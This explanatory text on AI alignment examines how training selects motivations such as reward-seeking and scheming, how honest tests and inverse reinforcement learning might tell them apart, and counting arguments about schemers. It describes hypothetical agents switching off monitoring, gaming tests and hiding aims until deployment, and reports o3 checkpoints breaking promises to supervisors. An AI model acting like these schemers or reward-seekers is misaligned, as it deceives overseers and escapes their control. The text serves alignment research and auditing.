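In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a grader (usually automated) gives the results a score called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Training also strengthens whichever patterns favoured those actions, so a motivation gains influence if acting on it earns reward. The more a motivation increases its own influence in this way, the *fitter* it is.

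For a coding agent, the relevant causes form a chain. Code that passes the tests earns reward, reward preserves a motivation's influence into deployment, and deployment may offer a route to long-run power. Three families of motivation can produce the highest-scoring behaviour, and they aim at different points in the chain:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment or at something that directly causes it. A reward-seeker, for example, aims at reward, while an influence-seeker aims to remain in control of the system's behaviour, even at the cost of some reward.
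- *Schemers* aim at something that influence would make possible, such as long-run power, and so need to reach deployment.
- *Mixtures of narrower drives* aim at things earlier in the chain, such as passing tests or pleasing a reviewer. Together these drives happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour, although none of them involves any idea of reward.

Motivations within a family can be equally hard to tell apart. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes a system that seeks reward for a whole task from one that seeks reward only for its current action. If the developers give a single reward at the end of the task, every action earns that same reward, and the two systems behave identically. But the system that cares only about its current action might be less likely to take over, because a takeover would require many actions.

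Training favours some motivations only while the system's options are limited. For example, an agent might aim to raise the reward figure in a log file. As long as passing tests is the only way to do that, training will strengthen the aim. If the agent learns to edit the file, the figure will rise but the reward used in training will not, and the aim will lose its advantage. Scheming also depends on good judgement, since a schemer that mistakes a training exercise for a real opportunity may expose itself.

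### Why the intended motivation can score worse

When the reward is flawed, the motivation that developers intend, such as doing what they ask, can drop out of the Rashomon set. If 30 of 1,000 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct code, an agent that always writes the code its developers want can pass at most 970 tasks, while one that aims to pass the tests can pass all 1,000. The Rashomon set would then exclude the intended motivation at a tolerance of one percentage point but include it at five.

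If developers repaired the tests, the intended motivation could earn the top score, but the other motivations would still earn it. Developers can also change the instructions. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable, so a model that follows instructions loses no reward. Redwood Research thinks this can bring aligned motivations close to the maximum reward.

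A system does not try every possible behaviour during training, so motivations that score below the maximum can survive. For example, a system that never attempts an exploit receives no reward for it. The behavioral selection model also barely covers what happens when a system reflects on its aims or keeps learning after deployment, either of which could change its motivations.

### One agent, four motivations

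Suppose a coding agent's training tests were all correct, so that the intended motivation scored as well as any other. After training, the developers credibly offer the agent a high reward for adding a security hole to a program that will pass its tests with or without it. Later, in deployment, the agent comes across a way to switch off the software that monitors it.

| Motivation | Ordinary training | Credible reward for a harmful act | Deployment, with a way to switch off monitoring |
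|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers want | Writes correct code | Declines | Leaves monitoring on |
| Get high reward | Writes correct code | Accepts | Unclear; may act as if still in training |
| Gain long-run power | Writes correct code | Declines, to protect its chance of deployment | Switches monitoring off when it expects to succeed |
| Narrow drives to pass tests and keep code tidy | Writes correct code | Ignores the offer | Leaves monitoring on, unless it makes a test fail |
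| **Separating test?** | No | Yes, but only for the reward-seeker | Yes for the schemer, but the harm is real |

Redwood Research calls experiments like the one in the third column *honest tests*, because the developers really will give the reward. A reward-seeker should accept the offer even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it, since it cares only about present reward. An influence-seeker or a schemer would decline so as not to be discovered. Declining is therefore evidence against reward-seeking, but it does not help an auditor tell a schemer from a system with the intended motivation, since both would decline.

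Even this evidence depends on whether the system believes the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the system to trust them, though Redwood Research warns that neither may work. If they train the system until it passes the test, they may only teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers, or replace it with an influence-seeker or a schemer.

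The deployment column is less certain for the reward-seeker, because "reward" may have no clear meaning once nobody is grading. The agent with narrow drives can do something dangerous without seeking power. For example, if the monitoring software made a test fail, the drive to pass tests could be enough to make the agent switch the software off.

Some experimental evidence supports the general point. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) showed that always complying and complying only when watched can earn identical reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. They used a model whose traits they had chosen to make this likely.

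### A separating test on a real model

A model that seeks reward and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about the grader.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

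The models were an early and a late checkpoint from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one.

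The documents had to set the grader against the leaders because, in preliminary experiments where they described only one authority, models assumed that others shared its preferences. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leaders must want it too. The researchers also checked the final method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leaders. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority for each model.

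The results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader drove the late version's choices in this setting, but they do not show why the grader mattered to it. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a schemer could produce the same result. An honest test might separate those two possibilities, since a schemer has a reason to decline the harmful offer. The results also come from unfinished versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released.

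### Inferring aims from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* studies the same ambiguity mathematically. It tries to infer an agent's *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or step, from the agent's behaviour. These numbers represent what the agent itself pursues, which may differ from what a grader rewards. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes a basic obstacle called *degeneracy*, in which a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observations.

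*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) gives a recipe for changing a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for end states. If a step from s to s′ had reward R, replace it with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the *discount factor*, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

Suppose a coding agent with γ = 0.9 can either submit a draft immediately or debug it first. Let Φ be 10 for the debugged code and 0 for everything else.

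| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the draft | 2 | 2 |
| Debug the draft | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Submit the debugged code | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |

Submitting at once is worth 2 under either reward function. Debugging first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 under R and 9 + 0.9 × (−6) = 3.6 under R′, so the agent debugs first in both cases. Yet R seems to describe an agent that values delivering good code, and R′ one that loves debugging and hates submitting the result.

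The recipe works because the extra terms cancel. After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state the same amount it gained on entering it. Over a whole path, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every path from that state.

The cancellation requires the right discount factor. If the rewards stayed the same but the agent became less patient, with γ = 0.4, debugging first would be worth 1.6 under R and 6.6 under R′. An agent with R would submit at once, while one with R′ would still debug. This change in patience therefore provides a test that separates the two reward functions.

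Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this result. They assume an agent that chooses partly at random but favours better actions, so how often it chooses each action reveals how strongly it prefers it. With 10 states and 4 actions per state, there are 40 unknown rewards. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so each state provides only three independent facts, or 30 in total. This leaves ten numbers undetermined, one per state, however long the observer watches. But watching the agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine all the rewards up to a constant.

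Cao and colleagues see the underlying challenge as separating the value of an immediate reward from the value of what it leads to. Telling a reward-seeker from a schemer poses the same challenge, because the reward-seeker values a good score in itself, while the schemer values what a good score will make possible.

### What varied environments can reveal

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two kinds. Some of it is *representational*, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each changes no behaviour in any environment, just as pricing everything in cents instead of dollars changes no purchase. The rest is *experimental*, meaning that observing the agent in a different environment could resolve it.

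In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, it values both, and the distances indicate how much.

Experimenters who can build any environment they like need surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and they find the worst state in the same way. They then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, adjusting the odds to narrow down that state's value. With 1,024 states, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to estimate the values of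 all the others to within 1% of the range between worst and best.

Real experimenters have less freedom to choose environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a mathematical condition for checking whether the available environments are varied enough to identify the reward function. Identification also depends on what kinds of reward are allowed. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states alone. If a reward can also depend on which state the agent came from, as R′ does, then the recipe above preserves the best behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor, so testing in more of them would not reveal the difference.

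Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this is often true when the agent stays in the environment where it was observed, but that it can break down badly when the environment changes. If an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward function can fit all the original behaviour and still give that action any value at all. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state that follows an action. An auditor would worry about actions such as trying to switch off monitoring, which might never have succeeded in training.

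These results also assume that the agent pursues its aims competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and treat behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns aims into actions. There are then at least three explanations for an agent that always leaves its monitoring on:

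- It wants monitoring and plans well.
- It wants to escape monitoring but always picks the worst way of achieving this.
- It wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

Reversing both an agent's aims and its planner leaves its behaviour unchanged in every environment, so further observation cannot rule out the reversed pair. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because describing the reversed pair takes only a little more than describing the original, and describing a habit takes hardly more than describing the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must bring in assumptions about what the agent wants or how it plans. They call the argument about simplicity semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the language of description and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

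The perverse planner is harmless when predicting a fixed system, because it never leads to a different action. But a milder version of the problem matters in audits. A model may leave its monitoring on because it doesn't want to turn it off, or because it failed to notice that it could. A more capable successor with the same aims might notice that it could. Auditors therefore need evidence about a model's abilities as well as its motivation.

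### How far the comparison with feature reliance goes

In a simple case, motivations and features pose exactly the same problem. Let G be how much the grader would approve of an action and D how much the developers would want it. Suppose that a system ranks its options by

wG + (1 − w)D = D + w(G − D).

If G equals D for every action available in training, w has no effect on behaviour. The equation has the same form as the one for two thermometers that always agree. Højmark and colleagues reversed the grader's preferences, which broke the link between two quantities that normally go together, just as shuffling one thermometer's readings would.

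The comparison is weaker when it comes to size, because a Rashomon ratio requires a defined model class and there is no agreed list of possible motivations. Any behaviour fits some mixture of narrow drives, with one drive for each situation, so a class that includes every such mixture rules nothing out. It is also unclear how to count motivations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that piece, any cheese or food in general. An analyst could count these as one goal or three.

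Amin and Singh calculate a volume for the set of reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour. The volume depends on which rewards they consider possible and how much weight they give each region of that range, so it reflects the analyst's choices, as it did in regression. An auditor testing for a particular motivation does not need a volume, only a situation in which that motivation would lead to different behaviour. But an AI that passes a series of such tests may still have a dangerous motivation that the auditor did not think of.

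An AI may also recognise that it is being tested, whereas a thermometer model given the input (1, −1) applies its weights as usual. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with the user because they took a conflict between grader and user for a test. They selected these examples by hand, so the examples show that models sometimes notice tests, but not how often. If a schemer believes it is being tested, its best option may be to act as a system with the intended motivation would, and the test then can't distinguish the two.

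This also limits what an auditor can conclude from Amin and Singh's result. Their experimenter controls every consequence of the agent's choices, but an AI that cares about what its developers will conclude is responding to a consequence outside the experiment. Højmark and colleagues reduced the problem by implanting beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt, and found no clear sign in the models' answers that the models doubted them. White-box evidence may also help, since it does not rely only on what a model chooses to do.

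A deeper objection is that goals may not be objective facts about a system. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures of goal-directedness capture how well a description fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the description. Several descriptions may fit equally well, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about what a network's internals can reveal, because running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have identified its task.

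Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goals can be useful heuristics if researchers are open about their assumptions. That is enough for an audit that treats a motivation as a description of behaviour. It is a factual question whether a model breaks more promises when it believes the grader rewards doing so, whatever one thinks about goals. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs, rather than a trait it has or lacks everywhere. Feature reliance is limited in the same way, because it also describes a model on particular data.

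## Does training pick from the set at random?

Training strongly favours some of the models that fit the data over others, so a Rashomon set may contain many dangerous models that training almost never produces. This is the best reason not to be alarmed by the size of such sets. But most of the evidence about what training favours concerns accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it may not extend to motivations.

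Suppose a set contains 1,000 models, of which 990 are unacceptable. If training were equally likely to return each model, 99% of runs would produce an unacceptable one. But if it returned each of the ten acceptable models in 9.9% of runs and each of the other 990 in about 0.001%, only about 1% of runs would produce an unacceptable model. The figures could also be reversed, with ten unacceptable models accounting for 99% of runs.

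The risk from a training procedure is therefore

P(unacceptable) = the sum of π(f) over every unacceptable model f

where π(f) is the probability that the procedure returns f. The definition of a Rashomon set does not include π, so nobody can work out this risk from the set alone.

### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out an argument for expecting schemers, the models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. It counts the goals that would lead a model to earn high reward:

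1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model must value the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, it has the same reason to collect coins now.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well in training.
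4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that performing well in training serves a long-term goal. If training would change the goal anyway, a model might gain little by cooperating.

Carlsmith doubts the fourth step, which treats every model as equally likely. A diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled and informal. Overall, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

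Even a huge imbalance in numbers may not determine which kind of model training produces. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal of any other kind, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates. Carlsmith points out that 100 steps could then overcome the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But those steps must favour non-schemers. If the two kinds of model behave identically in training, the reward cannot separate them, and any selection has to come from something else, such as the extra reasoning a schemer must do about when to cooperate, which might reduce its performance.

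### The reply from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a question researchers can check, whether a trained network will work on new data. A network that does must implement a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorised its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new data.

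One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions get almost every new problem wrong. Yet networks trained on this task learn to solve new problems.

The bad networks also exist in practice. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained "poisoned" networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though poisoned solutions were close to it in the space of weights.

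Belrose and Pope trace the counting argument's error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inside it. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint from anywhere in the circle. Picking a "random goal" is ambiguous in the same way. Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument and several related ones, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

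### Counting programs instead of functions

Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions. Many programs or settings can implement the same function, and simple functions can be implemented in more ways than complex ones.

Suppose a program has 20 bits. A general rule for some task takes five, and the other 15 can have any value without affecting what the program does, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs implement the rule. A program that memorises the training answers needs 12 bits to store them, and its other eight bits determine how it answers new questions. That gives 256 memorising programs, each computing a different function. A program drawn at random from all those that fit the training data would therefore implement the general rule more than 99% of the time, even though the rule is only one of the 257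 functions that fit.

If we count programs, we should therefore expect networks to generalise. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that this kind of counting still supports the worry about goals, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and a goal left to chance will usually be something else. He adds that the argument applies only to systems already capable of long-term planning and effective deception.

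A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* defends counting more generally, arguing that friendly systems will make up a tiny share of possible AI systems however we describe the space, unless we build very specific information into the description. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs evolved without great difficulty. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but considers it weaker the less it reflects how developers train these systems.

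### Gradient descent compared with random draws

Researchers can measure part of training's bias towards certain networks by comparing training with *guess and check*, which draws a network's weights at random until a setting fits the training data. If both methods return the same kinds of network, the bias comes mainly from the network's design, which gives some functions many more weight settings than others.

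Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for networks that sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained a network a million times on 10,000 images and recorded its answers to 100 test images. More than half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about 10⁻²³% contain three or fewer. Yet the trained networks averaged fewer than two errors, and 90% of the runs produced one of the same few tens of lists.

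Random draws tended to produce the same lists as training. The researchers could not make the draws directly, so they used a mathematical approximation for very wide networks. For the most common lists, the probabilities under training and random draws usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error rate was 1.9% for training and 1.6% for random draws.

Guess and check is feasible only with very small training sets, because a random yes-or-no function fits n cases with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a trillion for 40 cases. With such small sets, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent. According to Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent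 or the Architecture* (2024) identified confounding factors in those experiments and found guessing inferior, especially for wide networks.

Alexander and colleagues then proved that the answer can depend on a network's width and depth. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of neural networks in which the task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from partial measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the training data. As it gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect, although the proof for depth covers only linear networks. Gradient descent worked well throughout their experiments.

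The amount of training data may explain the rest of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the conflicting experiments used training sets of different sizes. They estimated how many weight settings of a simplified network, called a binary network, give each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over random draws generally shrank as the training set grew.

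Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random draws can generalise in ordinary networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and that we draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, at random from those that fit n training cases. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the larger network is wrong is at most about

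w × d × W × D / n

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the larger network's width roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this bound. The proof works because the small network fits inside the larger one in a great many ways. A weaker version of the bound holds even if someone has corrupted some of the training labels.

These results are strong evidence that drawing weights at random is very different from drawing functions at random. They may also explain the poisoned networks. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), such solutions may never turn up in ordinary training because they occupy so little of the space of weights.

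But the results are about inputs like the training data. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers to 100 ordinary test images, and Madhow and Wang's bound covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. The comparison between scheming and overfitting fails here because a schemer would pass a test on held-out data, while a network that has only memorised its training data would not. So evidence that training avoids overfitting doesn't show that it avoids scheming.

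The evidence on rare outcomes is also limited. A million runs would probably miss a result that occurs once in ten million, and agreement to within a factor of ten is too coarse to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% one.

### Do separate runs converge?

If every run ended at essentially the same network, an auditor could learn about all of them by studying one. According to *Random Initialisations Performing Above Chance and How to Find Them* (2022), networks with different starting weights typically find very similar functions. The paper examines a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that the networks are also similar inside, apart from the order of their hidden units. If the conjecture is right, then once the units are reordered to match, moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's doesn't increase the loss much.

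The language model experiments give us reason not to rely on this, since the BERT copies ended up in separate loss basins and the PolyPythias runs grew further apart on rare tokens.

Even models with exactly the same concepts could have different motivations. Carlsmith notes that schemers and non-schemers both need to understand ideas such as honesty and reward. The system described earlier ranks its options by wG + (1 − w)D, where G is the grader's approval and D is what the developers want. Two such systems could represent G and D identically but have different values of w.

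### Which motivation is simple?

Mingard and colleagues found that the functions favoured by random draws tended to be simple as well as accurate. Even if a preference for simple functions led training to prefer simple motivations, we might not be able to predict which motivation it would produce, because several may be simple. The simplest may also not be the one developers want.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an example from Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. This is encouraging, because many stranger rules would also have fitted the new episodes. But the fix worked because an agent that always went right now lost reward, whereas a schemer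 would lose none because it would collect the coin wherever it lay.

It is also unclear what "simple" means for a motivation. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the shortest program that could reproduce a model's algorithm from the number of weights the network uses for it. Program length depends on the programming language, while the number of weights is closer to the resource that is limited in training, because weights that one task doesn't need are available for others.

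By either standard, a schemer might have an advantage, since training could give it whichever long-term goal is simplest. Carlsmith tries to estimate how large this advantage could be. If a model with a trillion weights devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer can't save even that much, because it needs the concept too. It could save weights only in connecting a concept to its choices. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a 50-bit label can identify any of them, so at one weight per bit the saving would be about 50 weights at most.

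Carlsmith considers this difference very small, but whether it matters depends on how training turns simplicity into probability. If each extra bit halved the chance that training would produce a given model, 50 extra bits would reduce that chance by a factor of about 10¹⁵. With a preference for simplicity that strong, if maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, training a model to get gold coins should produce a schemer that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of this.

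A schemer's extra reasoning may count against it by taking up weights as well as time. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They make this argument briefly and don't measure the effect in a model capable of scheming.

### Where pretraining starts the search

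Developers who train a language model to act as an assistant or agent start from a pretrained model instead of random weights. The chance that training produces a particular motivation therefore depends partly on what is near that starting point.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models to explore the area around them. In models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of altered models that did better than the original on a task rose steadily with model size. The altered models that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others. A vote among the best 50 altered models mostly matched or beat standard training methods for the same training compute, though some of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

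A smaller experiment showed that pretraining determines which behaviors a network can reach through small changes to its weights. Gan and Isola pretrained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines. Adding noise to its weights then produced many different continuations of the kinds it had seen. Without pretraining, the same amount of noise had almost no effect, and a network pretrained only on straight lines showed little variety.

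Pretraining on human text might do something similar for motivations. The text contains many examples of people being honest and helpful, so later training may only need to strengthen an existing pattern. But it also contains examples of people who hide their aims to get ahead, such as the politicians and job candidates Carlsmith uses to introduce scheming. Belrose and Pope expect AI systems to reproduce the goal-directed behaviour in their training data, but they consider it an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. The emergent misalignment experiments suggest that some bad patterns are close to the pretrained model, since training on insecure code brought them out in several models. Gan and Isola measured skills, not motivations, so their results do not show how common schemers are near a pretrained model.

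### The probabilities an auditor needs

Before testing a model, an auditor who wants to estimate the risk that it is unacceptable needs π for the pipeline that produced it, including the pretraining data, rewards and training schedule. The published estimates for scheming do not provide π. Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% differ by a factor of 250, though they answer slightly different questions. Both are judgements about the arguments, not measured frequencies.

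Repeated training could narrow the range, but it would take many runs. Ten runs without a schemer would not quite rule out Carlsmith's figure at the usual 5% threshold, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 such runs. Both tests would also require a reliable way to tell whether each model was a schemer.

Researchers have measured how accuracy and refusals vary between training runs of small models, but no comparable measurements exist for the motivations of frontier models. An auditor can reasonably expect a well-trained model to handle ordinary inputs well, but any starting probability that the model is a schemer is an assumption, which the auditor should state and defend.

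## How many tests does it take to tell the candidates apart?

Telling a thousand equally good models apart can take a dozen tests or nearly a thousand, depending on how many models each test separates from the rest. An auditor may need fewer tests to *certify* that a model has a property than to *identify* which candidate it is, because certification requires only that every candidate consistent with the test results so far has the property.

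Suppose an auditor knows that a lending model is one of 500 candidates, 20 of which treat some pair of applicants differently when only their recorded race differs. If all 20 do this for the same pair, and the audited model treats that pair alike, the auditor needs only two queries to certify that it is not one of the 20. The auditor does not need to find out which of the other 480 it is.

### Certifying a property without identifying the model

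*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) develops this idea for a regulator who wants to know how much more often a model approves one group than another. The regulator knows the model class but not the model, and can send it inputs and see its answers. The models in the class that match every answer so far form the *version space*. The regulator computes the largest and smallest approval gaps in the version space and stops querying when they are at most 2δ apart. Reporting the midpoint then gives an error of at most δ.

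A recursion gives the number of queries that the best plan needs in the worst case. For a version space V whose gaps differ by at most 2δ, Cost(V) = 0. Otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of [ max over y of Cost(V after answer y to query x) ].

The regulator picks the most useful query x and allows for the least helpful answer y. If the recursion stopped only when one model was left, it would give the number of queries needed to identify the model. A single model has only one gap, so certifying never takes more queries than identifying. Yan and Zhang also show that even a close approximation to the number of queries needed for certification is computationally intractable in general, so the formula defines the best plan but gives no practical way to find it.

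They want the guarantee to cover the whole version space because a company could pass the audit and then switch to another model that gives the same answers. Certification is therefore much more demanding than estimation. In a version of one of their examples, every model refuses everyone in one group, while the other group has 10,000 applicants and the class contains a model for every possible pattern of answers to them. By a standard bound, 24 random queries are enough to estimate the current model's gap to within 0.25 with 90% probability. But if an auditor queries 4,000 applicants and the model refuses them all, the version space still includes a model that refuses everyone and one that approves the remaining 6,000. The auditor can certify only that the gap is between 0 and 0.6.

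Certification takes fewer queries when the answer to one query limits the possible answers to others. For some linear classifiers on well-behaved data, an auditor needs on the order of d × ln(1/δ) well-chosen queries, where d is the number of features and δ is the allowed error in the estimate. With 20 features and δ = 0.001, that is about 140 queries, ignoring constant factors. Random sampling would need on the order of a million for the same precision.

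Knowing only that a model is a large neural network tells an auditor almost nothing about its answers to untested inputs. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model class can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling. In the paper's experiments on tabular data, the model classes that could fit arbitrary labels more easily were also harder to audit.

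Choosing queries well can still reduce the number needed for an accurate estimate. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) audited a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased. They trained BERT models to match the answers it had given so far while making the measured bias as large or as small as possible, then queried the comments on which the high-bias and low-bias models disagreed most. The average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for sampling that balanced the groups. This is compatible with Godinot and colleagues' result, which concerns the worst model consistent with the answers, because Hartmann and colleagues measured the average error on one real classifier.

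Checking an agent's values can also take fewer experiments than recovering them. Amin and Singh's method takes 27 experiments to recover the values of 1,024 states to within 1%. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves that checking whether an agent's values match a known standard takes two experiments, however many states there are.

Two test environments could be enough. Amin and Singh's experimenter has to search for the odds at which a gamble is worth as much as each state, but a tester with a known standard can calculate those odds in advance. The tester then offers slightly better odds than these in every state of one environment, and slightly worse odds in every state of the other. An agent with the right values takes every gamble in the first environment and none in the second.

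The result assumes that the agent always acts optimally for some reward function and that the tester can build environments and see the agent's complete policy in each. Brown and colleagues show that exact certification is impossible if the tester can only ask for individual actions, because an agent that acts partly at random might choose differently next time.

### Policies that each differ in one place

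Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, ask how many queries it takes to identify an agent's policy. They consider the policies in a chosen class whose average discounted reward is within ε of the best possible. They describe each policy by its *occupancy*, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

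d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

where γ is the discount factor. The distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancies. *Capacity* is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius 1/H that cover all the near-optimal policies, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter. A capacity of 10 bits therefore means that it takes 1,024 balls to cover them. This is a different quantity from Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity, which measures how widely models' scores for one case are spread. It also depends on the class of policies, and Shihab and colleagues propose a training penalty that would shrink the set of candidates.

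Their auditor can name any state and learn exactly what the policy would do there. A set of candidates has *b-sparse signatures* if, in every state, all but at most b of them respond in the same way. With M equally likely candidates of this kind, an auditor who makes n queries identifies the right one with probability at most

(nb + 1)/M.

The proof is short. A query that gets the common response rules out at most b candidates. After n queries, at most nb candidates could have given themselves away, so the true one is among them with probability at most nb/M. If it is not, every response was the common one and at least M − nb candidates remain. The auditor can then only guess, with at most a 1/(M − nb) chance of being right. When nb is less than M, the total chance of success is at most

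nb/M + (M − nb)/M × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

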